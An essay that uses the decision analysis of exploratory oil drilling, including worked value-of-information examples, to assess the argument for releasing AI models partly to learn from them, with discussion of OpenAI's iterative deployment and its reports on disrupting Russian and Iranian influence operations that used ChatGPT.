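# Releasing an AI Model as Both a Sale and a Test: The Comparison with Exploratory Oil Wells

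## How oil wildcatters decided whether to drill

Operators drill an exploratory oil well, or wildcat well, where nobody has yet found oil. They drill to make money, but drilling is also the surest way to learn what lies underground, since cheaper tests made from the surface, such as seismic surveys, give only imperfect evidence about the rock below. A company that releases a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general models of its time, seems to be in a similar position. Releasing the model, which means making it available to users outside the company, brings in revenue and also shows how the model behaves in real use. Whether the resemblance is close enough to help decide when to release a model depends on how operators decide whether to drill, which researchers at Harvard analyzed in some detail in the 1950s and 1960s.

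Grayson's *Decisions under uncertainty* (1960) is the classic study of how wildcatters, the independent operators who drill exploratory oil wells, chose which wells to drill. Grayson does not compare oil drilling with AI.

### Grayson and the operators

C. Jackson Grayson Jr. taught accounting, covered crime for a New Orleans newspaper and served as an FBI agent before he took a doctorate at Harvard Business School, according to Freeman News (2017). His book grew out of his 1958 dissertation. According to the American Oil & Gas Historical Society, the dissertation is about independent producers in the Mid-Continent, the oil region around Oklahoma and Kansas, and a surviving typescript runs to 406 pages, with decision-tree diagrams bound in. Grayson later became a business-school dean and, in 1971, head of the commission that regulated prices for President Nixon.

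Howard Raiffa supervised the thesis. He was a mathematician who had moved to Harvard in 1957 and helped found the field of decision analysis. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls that Grayson wanted to describe how wildcatters made decisions, and that he got Grayson to advise them as well. The book therefore mixes a report on what operators did with an argument about what they should have done.

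Drilling a well was a big risk for a small firm. Novel Investor's *Decisions Under Uncertainty by C. Jackson Grayson Jr*, a set of reader's notes that quotes the book at length, gives the book's figures, which are based on 1956 data. About 1 wildcat in 9 found any petroleum, and some of those finds were too small to be profitable. About 1 in 42 found a million barrels or more. The decision to drill a well put almost $90,000 at stake on average, in the money of the time. The book also reports that about 80% of exploratory wells were dry holes, meaning that they found no oil worth producing. That is a little better than the wildcat figure, presumably because exploratory wells also included those at the edges of known fields. Time's *The Greatest Gamblers*, published when Ruth Sheldon Knowles's own book came out, reported that Knowles, an oil consultant who drilled wildcats herself, counted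 300,000 dry holes in the history of American oil and thought that wildcatters deliberately ignored them.

Grayson found that operators relied most on judgement, experience and hunch for wildcat wells, where the uncertainty was greatest. They began to put numbers on some of the factors only for development wells, which a firm drills in a field that it already knows to hold oil. He said that one might have expected this, but it meant that operators did their calculations mainly where they needed them least. Grayson objected to deciding "by mental process alone" because nobody can hold so many uncertain quantities in mind at once without error. An operator had to consider the odds of finding petroleum, the likely amount, the costs of drilling, development and production, the selling price, and whether the firm had the money. To value the acreage, most operators looked at what others had paid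 for leases nearby. The strongest influence on the managers who approved a well was how effectively somebody presented the prospect, so a poor prospect could win approval over a better one if its advocate was more persuasive.

Some firms used numerical odds. At Helmerich & Payne, according to Novel Investor, staff gave each prospect odds on three ranges of outcome (below expectations, most likely, above expectations), calculated the payoff for each, and used the annual rate of return on the discounted cash flow as a yardstick. They reported the figures to the decision-makers on standard forms. The firm counted past lease costs and geological spending as part of the investment. That is a mistake when deciding whether to drill now, because the money is already spent either way. It makes more sense for the firm's other purpose, which was to judge over the years whether exploration was profitable.

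Operators who disliked odds thought a number suggested more certainty than anyone could have about rock a mile down. They also objected that odds come from dice and other repeatable events, while a site gets its first well only once. Some feared that figures would make people timid. Grayson answered that a probability states a judgement precisely, so that a second person can understand it and combine it with other judgements, whereas "good" and "fair" mean different things to different geologists. He agreed that a first well cannot be repeated, but argued that most business decisions are also singular, so a theory of probability that covers only long series of identical trials is of little use to a business. The operator, in his view, needs a theory that admits degrees of belief.

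That answer leaves open whether the degrees of belief are accurate. Raiffa and his Harvard colleague Robert Schlaifer collected such judgements around 1960, mostly from design engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. By Raiffa's account, the experts gave numbers willingly but were overconfident, since ranges that should have contained the true value half the time contained it about a third of the time. Nobody seems to have a comparable figure for Grayson's operators. If they were also overconfident, anyone calculating with their odds would first have needed to spread them over a wider range of outcomes.

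### Raiffa's wildcatter problem

Raiffa later turned the drilling decision into a teaching example that is now the standard introduction to the subject. The version below follows the Harvard Mathematics Department's *The Oil Wildcatter*, with all sums in thousands of dollars.

A wildcatter holds an option on a site and must decide whether to drill before it expires. The site is dry, wet or soaking. Drilling costs 70. Net of that cost, he loses 70 if the site is dry, gains 50 if it is wet and gains 200 if it is soaking. If he doesn't drill, he gains 0. On his geologists' advice, he puts the probability of dry at 0.5, wet at 0.3 and soaking at 0.2. These are his prior probabilities, the ones he holds before seeing new evidence.

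The expected value of an action is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability. For drilling, it is 0.5 × (−70) + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 200 = 20. Walking away has an expected value of 0, so a wildcatter who goes by expected value alone drills, even though he thinks there is a 50% chance that the hole will be dry.

He can also pay 10 for a seismic survey first. In Raiffa's scheme, such a decision has four moves. The decider chooses an experiment, or chooses to run none, and chance determines the result. The decider then chooses a terminal action, the final choice that brings the payoff, and chance reveals the true state of affairs. Here the survey is the experiment, and the terminal action is drilling or walking away.

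The survey can show no structure in the rock, which is bad news, an open structure, which is middling, or a closed structure, which is very hopeful. What makes it informative is that these results turn up with different frequencies over different kinds of site. SAS Institute (1999), in *Oil Wildcatter's Problem with Sounding Test*, sets out the frequencies, which statisticians call likelihoods:

| True state | Prior probability | No structure | Open structure | Closed structure |
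|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Wet | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Soaking | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives the chance of that state and that result together. A dry site with no structure, for instance, has a chance of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30. Wet sites add 0.09 to the chance of seeing no structure and soaking ones add 0.02, for a total of 0.41. So if the survey shows no structure, the probability that the site is dry rises from 0.5 to 0.30/0.41, about 0.73. This step is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The same arithmetic for the other results gives a new expected value of drilling in each case:

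| Survey result | Chance of this result | Probability of a dry site afterwards | Expected value of drilling | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No structure | 0.41 | 0.73 | −30.5 | Walk away |
| Open structure | 0.35 | 0.43 | 32.9 | Drill |
| Closed structure | 0.24 | 0.21 | 87.5 | Drill |

The wildcatter values the whole plan by working backwards from the final decision. With the survey, he collects 0 in the first case, an average of 32.9 in the second and 87.5 in the third. Weighted by the probability of each case, these come to 32.5. Without the survey he expected 20, so the information is worth 12.5. After paying 10 for the survey he is left with 22.5, slightly more than he would expect from drilling without it.

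The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the decider learns something first. Here the survey is worth 12.5, all of which comes from the 41% of cases where it finds no structure and the wildcatter avoids an average loss of 30.5 by not drilling. When it finds an open or closed structure, he drills as he would have done anyway, so he gains nothing from the survey. The survey would also be worth nothing to him if the site were so promising that he would drill even after a bad result, however much he learned about the rock. If the survey costs more than 12.5, he should skip it and drill.

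The survey also makes him miss some oil, because in 11 cases out of 100 it shows no structure over a wet or soaking site and he walks away. With a perfect test, he would drill every wet or soaking site and no dry ones, for an expected value of 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 200, or 55. That is 35 more than he expects without any test, so no test of this site could be worth more than 35 to him. He can calculate this limit quickly and without knowing how accurate the survey is, so he could reject a survey priced at 40 at once. Petroleum geophysicists later adopted the method. *Estimating the value of geophysics decision analysis* describes solving a decision tree backward in the same way, using Bayes' theorem to account for imperfect seismic data, and traces a general version to a 1975 work by Newendorp.

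### Ruin before the average

The usual defence of expected value is that people who follow it over many decisions will do better than people who do not. Grayson saw that a small operator might not stay in business long enough to benefit. A success rate of 1 in 9 means that the proportion of successful wells tends towards 1 in 9 as more are drilled. Over a short run the proportion can be very different, but some operators thought that nine wells would include one success.

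These calculations use his figures and assume that each wildcat has the same odds and that the results are independent. Nine wildcats would have cost about $800,000, with a 35% chance (8/9 to the ninth power) that all of them found nothing. To have a 90% chance of at least one find of any size, an operator would have had to drill 20, at a cost of about $1.8 million. A 90% chance of a million-barrel field would have required 96, which a large company could afford. Grayson compared a wildcatter with little money to a man who drowns in a stream whose average depth is two feet. With enough for only five or six wells, the wildcatter could easily run out of money before finding oil, even if every site had the same expected value for him as for a large company.

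His remedy was to replace dollars with utility, a measure of what a sum is worth to a particular person. The idea goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century, and in the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to construct such a measure from a person's choices among gambles. Oil & Gas Journal's *Software Uses Risk Attitude in Prospect Appraisal* credits Grayson as the first to recommend it for oil exploration and gives the same reason for using it, that deciding by expected value alone assumes the firm has unlimited capital and does not mind risk.

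Grayson gave the example of two people with equal bank balances who are each offered a game of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. A survivor wins $60,000, and the estate of a player who dies pays $6,000. The expected monetary value of playing is $49,000, but one of the two may still refuse, however large the prize.

The Harvard version of the wildcatter problem shows how the method works in a less dramatic case. The wildcatter now has 100 of his own, dislikes risk, and answers some questions about imaginary bets. He is indifferent between keeping his 100 and taking an even chance of ending up with nothing or 400. If having nothing has a utility of 0 and having 400 has a utility of 1, then having 100 has a utility of 0.5. He values a certain 200 the same as an even chance of 100 or 400, so 200 has a utility of 0.75. He would pay up to 60 to insure himself against an even chance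 of losing everything, so having 40 left has a utility of 0.25. The five points lie on a curve that climbs steeply at first and then flattens, because each further dollar adds less utility for a risk-averse person.

In the earlier drilling decision, drilling at once would leave the wildcatter with 30, 150 or 300. Reading the utilities of these amounts off straight lines drawn between the five points gives a weighted average of about 0.46, compared with 0.5 for keeping his 100. He should therefore not drill, even though the well has an expected value of 20. Any other curve that fits his answers and never bends upwards leads to the same decision.

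Whether to buy the survey is a closer decision. If straight lines connect the points from the wildcatter's answers, buying the survey and acting on the result scores 0.495, slightly worse than doing nothing. A smooth curve through the same points runs a little above the lines, and one reasonable version gives 0.507, slightly better than doing nothing. The decision therefore depends on how the points are connected, which his answers do not determine. An analyst who reported either figure to three decimals without mentioning this would mislead him.

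The wildcatter can also sell part of the well. With a half share, he would lose 35 or gain 25 or 100, and on the same smooth utility curve this share has an expected utility of about 0.505, compared with 0.47 for the whole well. In general, on any smooth utility curve, a small enough share of a venture with positive expected value is worth having. Raiffa mentions risk sharing and the formation of syndicates as a main concern of Grayson's thesis. Operators needed less persuasion to accept this part of the theory than any other, since they only had to take a partner.

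The curves themselves may be unreliable, because they rest on answers to hypothetical questions. Borch (1965), in *The Economics of Uncertainty VI*, warned that sensible people may well make mistakes when they say how they would choose in situations they have never faced. The early laboratory results he reviewed were mixed. In one experiment, 4 of 19 Stanford students made choices that no utility function could represent. Curves drawn for real businessmen did not have the textbook shape. Wehrung, in *Risk taking over gains and losses*, cites a reanalysis by Fishburn and Kochenberger of business utility curves, including Grayson's, which found that most showed a taste for risk when it came to losses. An operator with such a curve would rather gamble on breaking even than accept a certain loss, and a method that maximised his utility would favour that gamble.

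The broadest criticism came half a century after Grayson's book. *Risky Curves* (Friedman and Sunder, 2011) reviewed 60 years of attempts to measure utility curves and concluded that none had proved useful for predicting what people would choose in new situations. Among more than a hundred farmers in India, for instance, wealth, schooling, age and caste had no significant effect on measured risk aversion, but luck in earlier rounds of the experiment did. The same could easily have been true of some wildcatters. Grayson could reply that he offered the curve as advice and never claimed that people follow it. That is partly fair, but the advice is based on the curve. If the curve changes with last month's results, the recommendation changes too, and operators lose the consistency that Grayson most wanted for them.

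His point about ruin does not depend on the curve, though, because it follows from the odds and the size of the bank account. Firms used rougher methods to act on it. According to Novel Investor, most of them demanded a high minimum ratio of profit to risk, partly to protect themselves against a run of failures. The AAPG Wiki, a reference work for petroleum geologists, notes that companies short of capital often pass over the option with the highest expected value because it ties up too much money.

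### Information for the next well

In everything described above, the wildcatter gets his information before he drills. He pays for a survey and uses the results to decide whether to drill. In the Harvard problem, he also consults records of earlier wells in the same basin when he sets his odds, but nobody drills a well partly to learn about the site next door.

Grayson's own position on this is less certain. In the passages that Novel Investor quotes, he weighs the cost of new information against how much it reduces uncertainty, and he recommends staying flexible while information is sparse. He doesn't put a value there on what one well's result contributes to decisions about later wells. The closest is a remark from Helmerich & Payne, whose managers expected to learn from their file of past prospects by using it as a running evaluation of the whole business of finding oil. That concerns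 the economics of the trade more than the geology of the next site. Grayson's 402-page book may well cover more than the quoted passages, and operators who drilled in the same region for years almost certainly took account of their neighbours' dry holes.

The explicit treatment seems to come mostly from later authors. A 1975 conference volume from the Kansas Geological Survey includes D. A. Singer's paper "The Area of Influence of an Exploratory Hole". *A Decision Making Strategy for the Appraisal of Newly Discovered Oil Fields* is about a firm that has just discovered a field and does not yet know whether it is worth developing. The firm can declare the field commercial, declare it non-commercial, or postpone the decision and drill appraisal wells to find out.

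## When drilling a well is also the test

A firm drills an appraisal well mainly for information and a wildcat mainly in the hope of oil, but any well serves both purposes to some degree. Raiffa's textbook problem leaves this out because it has only one site, so the wildcatter has nothing left to decide once he has drilled. If he also holds a second site over the same rock, drilling the first is both the terminal action for that site and an experiment for the second.

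The worth of drilling the first well then has two parts:

*worth of the first well = its own expected profit + the expected gain in later decisions*

The result of a well can improve the driller's later decisions. That gain is the result's value of information, and he calculates it much as he would for a survey. It is never negative, because he can always ignore the result. A well that would lose money on its own can therefore be worth drilling if this gain covers the loss.

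### An example with two sites

Suppose a well costs 70 to drill and the oil at a site that has any is worth 200 (in thousands of dollars, as before). Each of two sites has a 0.3 chance of oil. Each well on its own has an expected value of 0.3 × 200 − 70 = −10, so a driller who considers the sites separately drills neither.

Now suppose that the second site has oil exactly when the first one does. The driller starts with the first site. Seven times in ten it is dry, so he loses 70 and doesn't drill the second. Three times in ten he finds oil and makes 130, then drills the second site and makes another 130. The plan's expected profit is 0.7 × (−70) + 0.3 × 260, or 29. The first well's own expected profit is still −10, but learning its result before deciding whether to drill the second site adds 0.3 × 130, or 39.

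Real sites are rarely linked so tightly. Suppose success at the first site raises the second site's chance from 0.3 to 0.6. The second well then has an expected profit of 50. The driller drills it three times in ten, which adds 15, and subtracting the first well's expected loss of 10 leaves the plan worth 5. If the first well is dry, the second site's chance falls to about 0.17 and he stops. The chance falls because the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, must average 0.3. If the sites are independent, the second site's chance stays at 0.3 whatever happens at the first, so he never drills it and his expected loss is 10.

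| Chance of oil at the second site after a success | Expected profit of the second well after a success | Expected gain in later decisions | Worth of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 39 | 29 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.52 | 33 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.3 (independent) | −10, so he does not drill | 0 | −10 |

He breaks even when 0.3 × (200 × chance − 70) equals 10, which is at a chance of about 0.52. If the chance is above 0.35, he would drill the second site after a success at the first, but between 0.35 and 0.52 the expected gain from doing so is too small to cover the expected loss of 10 on the first well.

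With more sites, a weaker link between them is enough to justify the first well. If success there raised the chance elsewhere only to 0.4, each further site would add 3, and four of them would make the first well worth drilling even if he learned nothing more from the later ones.

Raiffa's survey was useful only when its result was bad. Here the driller would otherwise leave the second site alone, so only a good result from the first well changes his decision. He also has to be able to afford the loss if the first well is dry. Even when the two sites always match and the plan is worth 29 on average, he loses 70 seven times in ten, so Grayson's point about small operators running out of money fully applies.

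### Choosing wells for what they reveal

The best-known calculation of this kind came from a consulting job for an oil company that wanted to rank its deep-water prospects. *Optimal Sequential Exploration* (Bickel and Smith, 2006) works through a simplified version with six wells. Each well had a negative expected value on its own, between −$0.2 million and −$2.85 million, so a company that had to choose which wells to drill before seeing any results would do best to drill none.

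The company's experts judged how much success at one site would raise the chance of success at each of the others. Based on those judgements, the company's best plan is to drill well 3 first and quit if it is dry. If well 3 succeeds, the company drills well 6 next, and then chooses among the remaining wells according to what it has found. The plan is worth $14.4 million, with well 3 itself contributing −$0.55 million and the later decisions contributing $14.95 million.

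Well 4 had the best chance of success, at 83%, but the plan never includes it. A success would have brought in little and a failure would have cost a lot, so drilling it would have lost money on average. Its result would also have given no information about the other five wells.

The choice of first well is sensitive to small changes. If success at well 5 were worth $41 million instead of $40 million, the company should start with well 2. Choosing the wrong first well here would lose relatively little, since starting with well 2 was already worth $14.34 million. Ignoring the links between wells is much more expensive. When Bickel and Smith simulated 5,000 versions of the problem with randomly drawn probabilities, ignoring the links cost $15.25 million on average, about 18% of what the best plan would have earned.

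If every site already looks worth drilling, testing one first is valuable because a failure can keep the driller from losing money on the others. Smith and Thompson (2004), in *Managing a Portfolio of Real Options*, give an example with three sites, each of which costs $80 million to drill and has slightly more than an 80% chance of returning $100 million. A firm that drills all three regardless of results has an expected profit of $3.3 million. If it starts with the least promising site and stops if that fails, its expected profit rises to $15.12 million, because a failure there lowers the chance of success at each of the other two to about 50%, too low to justify drilling.

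Smith and Thompson use this example to show that the order of drilling matters, though here it matters only slightly. With the same probabilities, a firm that starts with the most promising site and stops after bad news can expect $14.8 million, so nearly all of the improvement comes from being willing to stop.

They also derive the value of stopping when there are two sites. It equals the drilling costs the firm expects to save minus the revenue it expects to miss because the second site had oil. For the invented sites with the 0.6 link, this gives the same answer as before. Drilling both regardless would be worth −20. Stopping after a dry first well saves an expected 0.7 × 70, or 49, in drilling costs and misses an expected 0.12 × 200, or 24, in revenue. That is a net gain of 25, so the plan is worth 5.

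A firm may therefore prefer sites that are likely to succeed or fail together, contrary to the usual advice to spread risks. Smith and Thompson, in *Rational Plunging and the Option Value of Sequential Investment*, make this argument about oil exploration. *Diversification and the Value of Exploration Portfolios* (2005) extends it to investors who dislike risk, on the grounds that they too can stop exploring if early results are discouraging.

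However, the best plan depends on a company's risk tolerance, which is roughly the largest sum for which it would accept a bet with even chances of winning that sum or losing half of it. Bickel and Smith repeated their calculation for different risk tolerances. When the tolerance was below $92 million, the best plan was to drill none of the six wells, even though a company indifferent to risk would value them at $14.4 million.

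### Paying attention and planning ahead

A firm can learn from each well it drills without ever choosing one for what it might reveal. It drills whichever site looks most profitable, revises its odds of finding oil, and repeats. How much it loses by not planning further ahead depends on the sites.

*Dynamic Decision Making for Graphical Models Applied to Oil Exploration* (Martinelli, Eidsvik and Hauge, 2012) includes a small invented example with six linked sites, all with expected values close to zero. A plan that ignores the links is worth 0.63 in the example's units, one that revises the odds after each well is worth 1.67, and the best possible plan is worth 4.96. The two simpler plans both start with the site that has the highest expected value, although it has an 80% chance of being dry. The best plan starts with a site that is worth almost nothing by itself, then moves to a neighbouring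 site if it finds oil or gas and to a different area if it doesn't.

The difference is much smaller in a realistic case. Brown and Smith (2013), in *Optimal Sequential Exploration*, a separate paper with the same main title as the one on six wells, studied 25 possible drilling sites in the Norwegian North Sea, using a model of the geology that other researchers had built with experts from the oil company Statoil. They describe the problem as a trade-off between earning and learning. They ran it once on the assumption that the deep source rocks had certainly produced gas, and once with that left uncertain, including a 20% chance that each source area had produced nothing. The expected values, in millions of dollars, were:

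| Method | Source rocks uncertain | Source rocks known |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the results of earlier wells | 12,272 | 20,217 |
| Revise the odds after each well, then drill the most profitable site | 16,915 | 22,714 |
| Also plan for what each well would reveal about its neighbours | 17,717 | 23,150 |

Learning added 44% to the value of the simplest method where less was known, and 15% where more was known. But in both cases about 85% of the gain came from revising the odds, which requires no special choice of wells. Many of the 25 sites were worth drilling anyway, so the firm would have got information from them even without planning to.

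In Bickel and Smith's six wells, by contrast, a company that looked only at the next well's profit would never have started drilling. Planning for information therefore matters most when the first step isn't profitable on its own. A bad investment is also easiest to justify in that situation, by pointing to how much the company will learn from it.

Brown and Smith also found that an informative site is only worth drilling early if the firm expects to use the information soon. Site 9A had a negative expected value, but it was cheap to drill and revealed a lot about the sites around it. It was the best site to drill first in its group if the firm was going to continue there, but a firm that was likely to leave for a long time after one well should drill the site with the highest expected value instead.

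Mining researchers are now working on the same problem. *Bayesian deep learning integration of geophysical and drilling data for 3D prediction* (2026), a study of a copper prospect, describes recent methods that rank possible drill holes by how much each is expected to reduce uncertainty about the ore. In an open-pit mine, every block miners dig out brings in revenue, and its metal content is also evidence about the blocks next to it.

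In *Adaptive mine planning under geological uncertainty*, Khalifi, Caers and colleagues (2026) compared two plans for a simulated copper and gold mine, one fixed and one that changed as digging revealed more. The adaptive plan earned $8.4 million more when the planners' initial beliefs were sound, and up to $44.6 million more when those beliefs were off by 10%. Some of that gain comes from being free to change the plan, so not all of it can be credited to digging certain blocks for what they reveal.

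All these figures are calculations, not money that a firm earned by following the plan. They depend on someone's judgement of how closely the sites are linked, and Raiffa's overconfident experts are a reason to be careful with such judgements. If a driller thinks success at the first of the two invented sites would raise the second's chance of success to 0.6, he expects to gain 5. If the true chance is 0.45, he can expect to lose 4.

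### From wells to model releases

Bickel and Smith suggest that drug companies could use part of their method for similar compounds, and Brown and Smith mention choosing which advertisement to show on a web page. Neither paper discusses releasing an AI model, so the analogy below goes beyond what they propose.

| Oil exploration | Model release |
|---|---|
| Seismic survey | Pre-release test, meaning any evaluation made before outside users have the model |
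| Exploratory well | Release |
| Oil | Revenue |
| Dry hole | Failed or harmful release |
| Next site | Next model |
| Shared geology | Whatever successive models have in common, such as training methods, safeguards and users |

On this analogy, a release is worth its own expected profit plus what the developer can expect to gain from making better decisions later. A developer could reasonably release a model at a loss if what it learned would improve its later decisions enough to make up for the loss. It could also have a reason to release a profitable model sooner than the profit alone would justify.

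The same formula limits how much value a company can claim for what it learns from a release. If the company would release its next model at the same time and with the same safeguards whatever happened with this one, nothing its researchers learn improves its later decisions, so the gain is zero.

The dry hole is the loosest match in the table. It represents a single kind of failure, but a release can fail because few people want the model or because the model does damage, and either can happen alone. The drilling problem can't represent a model that sells well and also hurts people, because a well can't both strike oil and be dry.

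### Five conditions

The argument for drilling a well or releasing an AI model that would lose money on its own depends on five conditions. The two-site example shows how each condition supports the argument.

1. **No cheaper test gives the same answer.** If a survey could show for certain whether the first site had oil, the driller would pay up to 49 for it before drilling, since that is what he expects to waste on a dry hole (0.7 × 70). Oil firms do not have surveys that good, so they use surveys and wells together. Barros, Meireles and Silva (2025), in *Optimizing Information Asset Investment Strategies in the Exploratory Phase*, put spending on information such as seismic surveys at typically 15% to 20% of exploration investment. In their simulations, firms did better by buying high-quality data early than by adding to it in stages, particularly when many firms were bidding for the same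 acreage. With a model, the value of learning by release similarly depends on how much the developer could have found out beforehand for less.

2. **The driller can stop after bad news.** If he has committed himself to both wells, the plan is worth −20 however closely the sites are linked, because he can no longer act on what he learns. Oil companies can often stop. Smith and McCardle, in *Valuing Oil Properties*, give the example of a company that abandons an exploration effort when early results are disappointing. For a model developer, stopping could mean holding back the next model or withdrawing the one that is already in use. A driller rarely has to think about the second of these, since a dry hole that he has sealed and left costs him little more.

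3. **The driller bears the loss, and the loss is bounded.** Suppose that a dry first well also does 30 of damage to a neighbour who gets no compensation. With the 0.6 link the driller still expects to gain 5, but he and the neighbour together expect to lose 16, so he drills a well that makes the two of them worse off overall. The size of the worst outcome matters as well. In the example he can lose no more than 70 on the first well. A 1% chance of a further loss of 3,000 would take 30 off the value of the plan, enough to cancel it even when the two sites always match. A loss large enough to ruin him would also leave him with no later decisions to improve. In the case of a release, the losses to count include external harm, meaning harm to people other than the developer and its customers.

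4. **The income and the news depend on the same fact.** A driller earns money if there is oil, and whether there is oil is also what he needs to know about the next site. The mine that Khalifi and colleagues simulated works in the same way, because the metal in a block determines both what it earns and what the planners learn from it. Now suppose that investors pay the driller 80 for every well, dry or not. He makes a profit of 10 each time and has a reason to continue after any number of dry holes, while anyone who judged the sites by his earnings would learn nothing about the rock. If a developer wants to know whether a model is safe, this condition holds only to the extent that an unsafe model also earns less.

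5. **The result bears on later choices.** The sites have to be linked, and the link has to be strong enough to change a decision. Bickel and Smith's well 4 fails because its result says nothing about the other wells. Smith and Thompson show that a link is not always enough: if two sites are both worth drilling, and would still be worth drilling after a failure at the other, then neither result has any value for the choice that remains. For a developer, the next model has to be similar enough for the lesson to carry over, and the decision about it has to be still open when the lesson arrives. The driller must also be the one who uses the result, since a neighbour with the adjoining lease can learn from his well without paying for it.

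## The case for releasing a model in order to learn

OpenAI is the best-known advocate of releasing models in order to learn from them, a practice it calls iterative deployment. It releases a model, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. OpenAI once held nearly the opposite view, and its reasons for changing its mind make up most of the case for iterative deployment.

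### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

In 2019 OpenAI at first decided not to release its new language model, GPT-2, because it feared malicious uses. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that decision by a belief the company has since given up. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work, to arrive in a single jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. A developer that expects such a jump can learn little about AGI from earlier systems. It can only practise, by treating each system with much more caution than its apparent power calls for, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

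OpenAI now expects the first AGI to be one in a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is continuous in this way, the next system will resemble the current one, so studying how people use the current one shows how to make the next one safe. OpenAI concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". The claim that successive systems resemble each other is like a driller's claim that neighbouring sites share the same geology.

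The release of ChatGPT, which made OpenAI famous, was partly a test. In *Reflections*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recalls that in 2022 the staff noticed how much developers enjoyed talking to one of the company's models on a trial page. They built a chat demo around the experience, partly because they thought it would help them make the models better and safer. They launched it on November 30, 2022, and a little over two years later it had more than 300 million weekly users. Altman adds that when the company started, nobody there knew that it would have to sell products or would need so much capital.

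In the same post, from January 2025, Altman writes that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it gradually, give society time to adapt, and learn from experience. He told Bloomberg that month that the only appropriate way to address the long-term risk from extremely capable AI is "to ship product and learn", as quoted in a reader's comment on *OpenAI 10 Reflections*, a post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. He had already told a Stanford audience that OpenAI ships imperfect products but has "a very tight feedback loop", according to the transcript in STVP's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money* (2024). In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), he called iterative deployment one of the company's best decisions and wrote that it had been quite controversial at first but had since become the industry standard.

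Besides learning about its models, OpenAI wants iterative deployment to give society time to adapt and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. These may be good reasons to release a model, but they are separate from the learning argument. Users would benefit just as much if OpenAI learned nothing. Society's adaptation does involve learning, but it is other people who learn, and they use what they learn to make their own decisions.

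OpenAI also describes lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones, and it accepts that a future model's risks could outweigh its benefits. In that case it might test the model only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed but not the model itself. So OpenAI's stated policy is to learn by releasing models while the losses are tolerable. It is less clear how it would know when they had stopped being tolerable, since it releases models partly to find out how large the losses are.

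Mowshowitz broadly supports the strategy for present models, but thinks OpenAI has drawn the wrong lesson from GPT-2. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he argues that critics wanted OpenAI to publish the full model immediately for anyone to run, before anybody knew what people would do with it. People turned out to do nothing very harmful with it, so the caution looks silly, but only in hindsight. This seems right. If somebody finds oil at a site that an operator passed up, that doesn't show that the operator misjudged the odds.

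Mowshowitz also doubts that progress is as continuous as OpenAI says. He lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, among the releases that may already have been jumps. He worries most about a future jump at which safety methods stop working just as the model becomes capable enough for a failure to be dangerous. Both could easily happen at once, because greater capability may be what makes the methods fail. OpenAI's argument depends on lessons carrying over from one model to the next. But even if they do, he says, iterative deployment is a good idea only if the developer uses it partly to work out when to stop.

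### What only use can show

The argument also works only if there is something important that a developer cannot learn any other way. The University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans thinks the effects of mass use are the main example. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) says that laboratory work can identify an AI system's direct effects but may miss what happens once people change their behaviour in response. AI could make students harder to assess and so less motivated, but also give them new and more personal ways to learn over the longer term. A social media algorithm could look harmless in a short trial and still have broad effects on behaviour later. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language account of his work from *Economic Policy*, the journal that published it, adds the costs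 of misinformation and the question of whether AI will replace workers.

People who set out to misuse a model are another example. A tester can ask a model for propaganda and judge the result, but has to guess what a working propagandist would want from it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes in detail what two groups of propagandists wanted. OpenAI named the Russian operation "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines", and banned the accounts behind both.

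The Russian operators ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that local employees did genuine research for it, apparently without knowing who they were working for. The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. They used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write pitches to editors.

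A pre-release test could have shown that the model was able to forge a document or improve an article, but it would have been much less likely to reveal what the operators mostly used it for. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians seem to have used ChatGPT mainly to write progress reports to their superiors, and forgeries were a minority of the workload. OpenAI also found that false stories placed in established media apparently reached more people than campaigns built on fake social media accounts, which helps in deciding where to look for the next operation. OpenAI was most struck by how closely both campaigns resembled complex influence operations from before AI.

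The evidence is skewed, however. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians' use of AI as a shortcut had helped get them caught. Operators who kept their plans out of ChatGPT would have been harder to find, so OpenAI probably learns about misuse disproportionately from careless people. The internal reports were also unreliable in places, because the Russians took credit for events they had not caused.

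Adversaries react to what a company does about them, a complication that drillers never face. In October 2024 OpenAI exposed a Russian operation it called "Stop News". A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that the company had banned a new set of accounts linked to the same operation, which was also trying to make videos with other companies' AI tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says more generally that such groups may use different AI models at different points in their work. The Social Research Center was the second Russian front of its kind in about six weeks. The first, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), was a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

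The case for learning about adversaries from use is strong, because no test that a developer designs in advance can include their reaction to its safeguards. But these lessons go out of date in a way that a well log does not, and one company sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own models.

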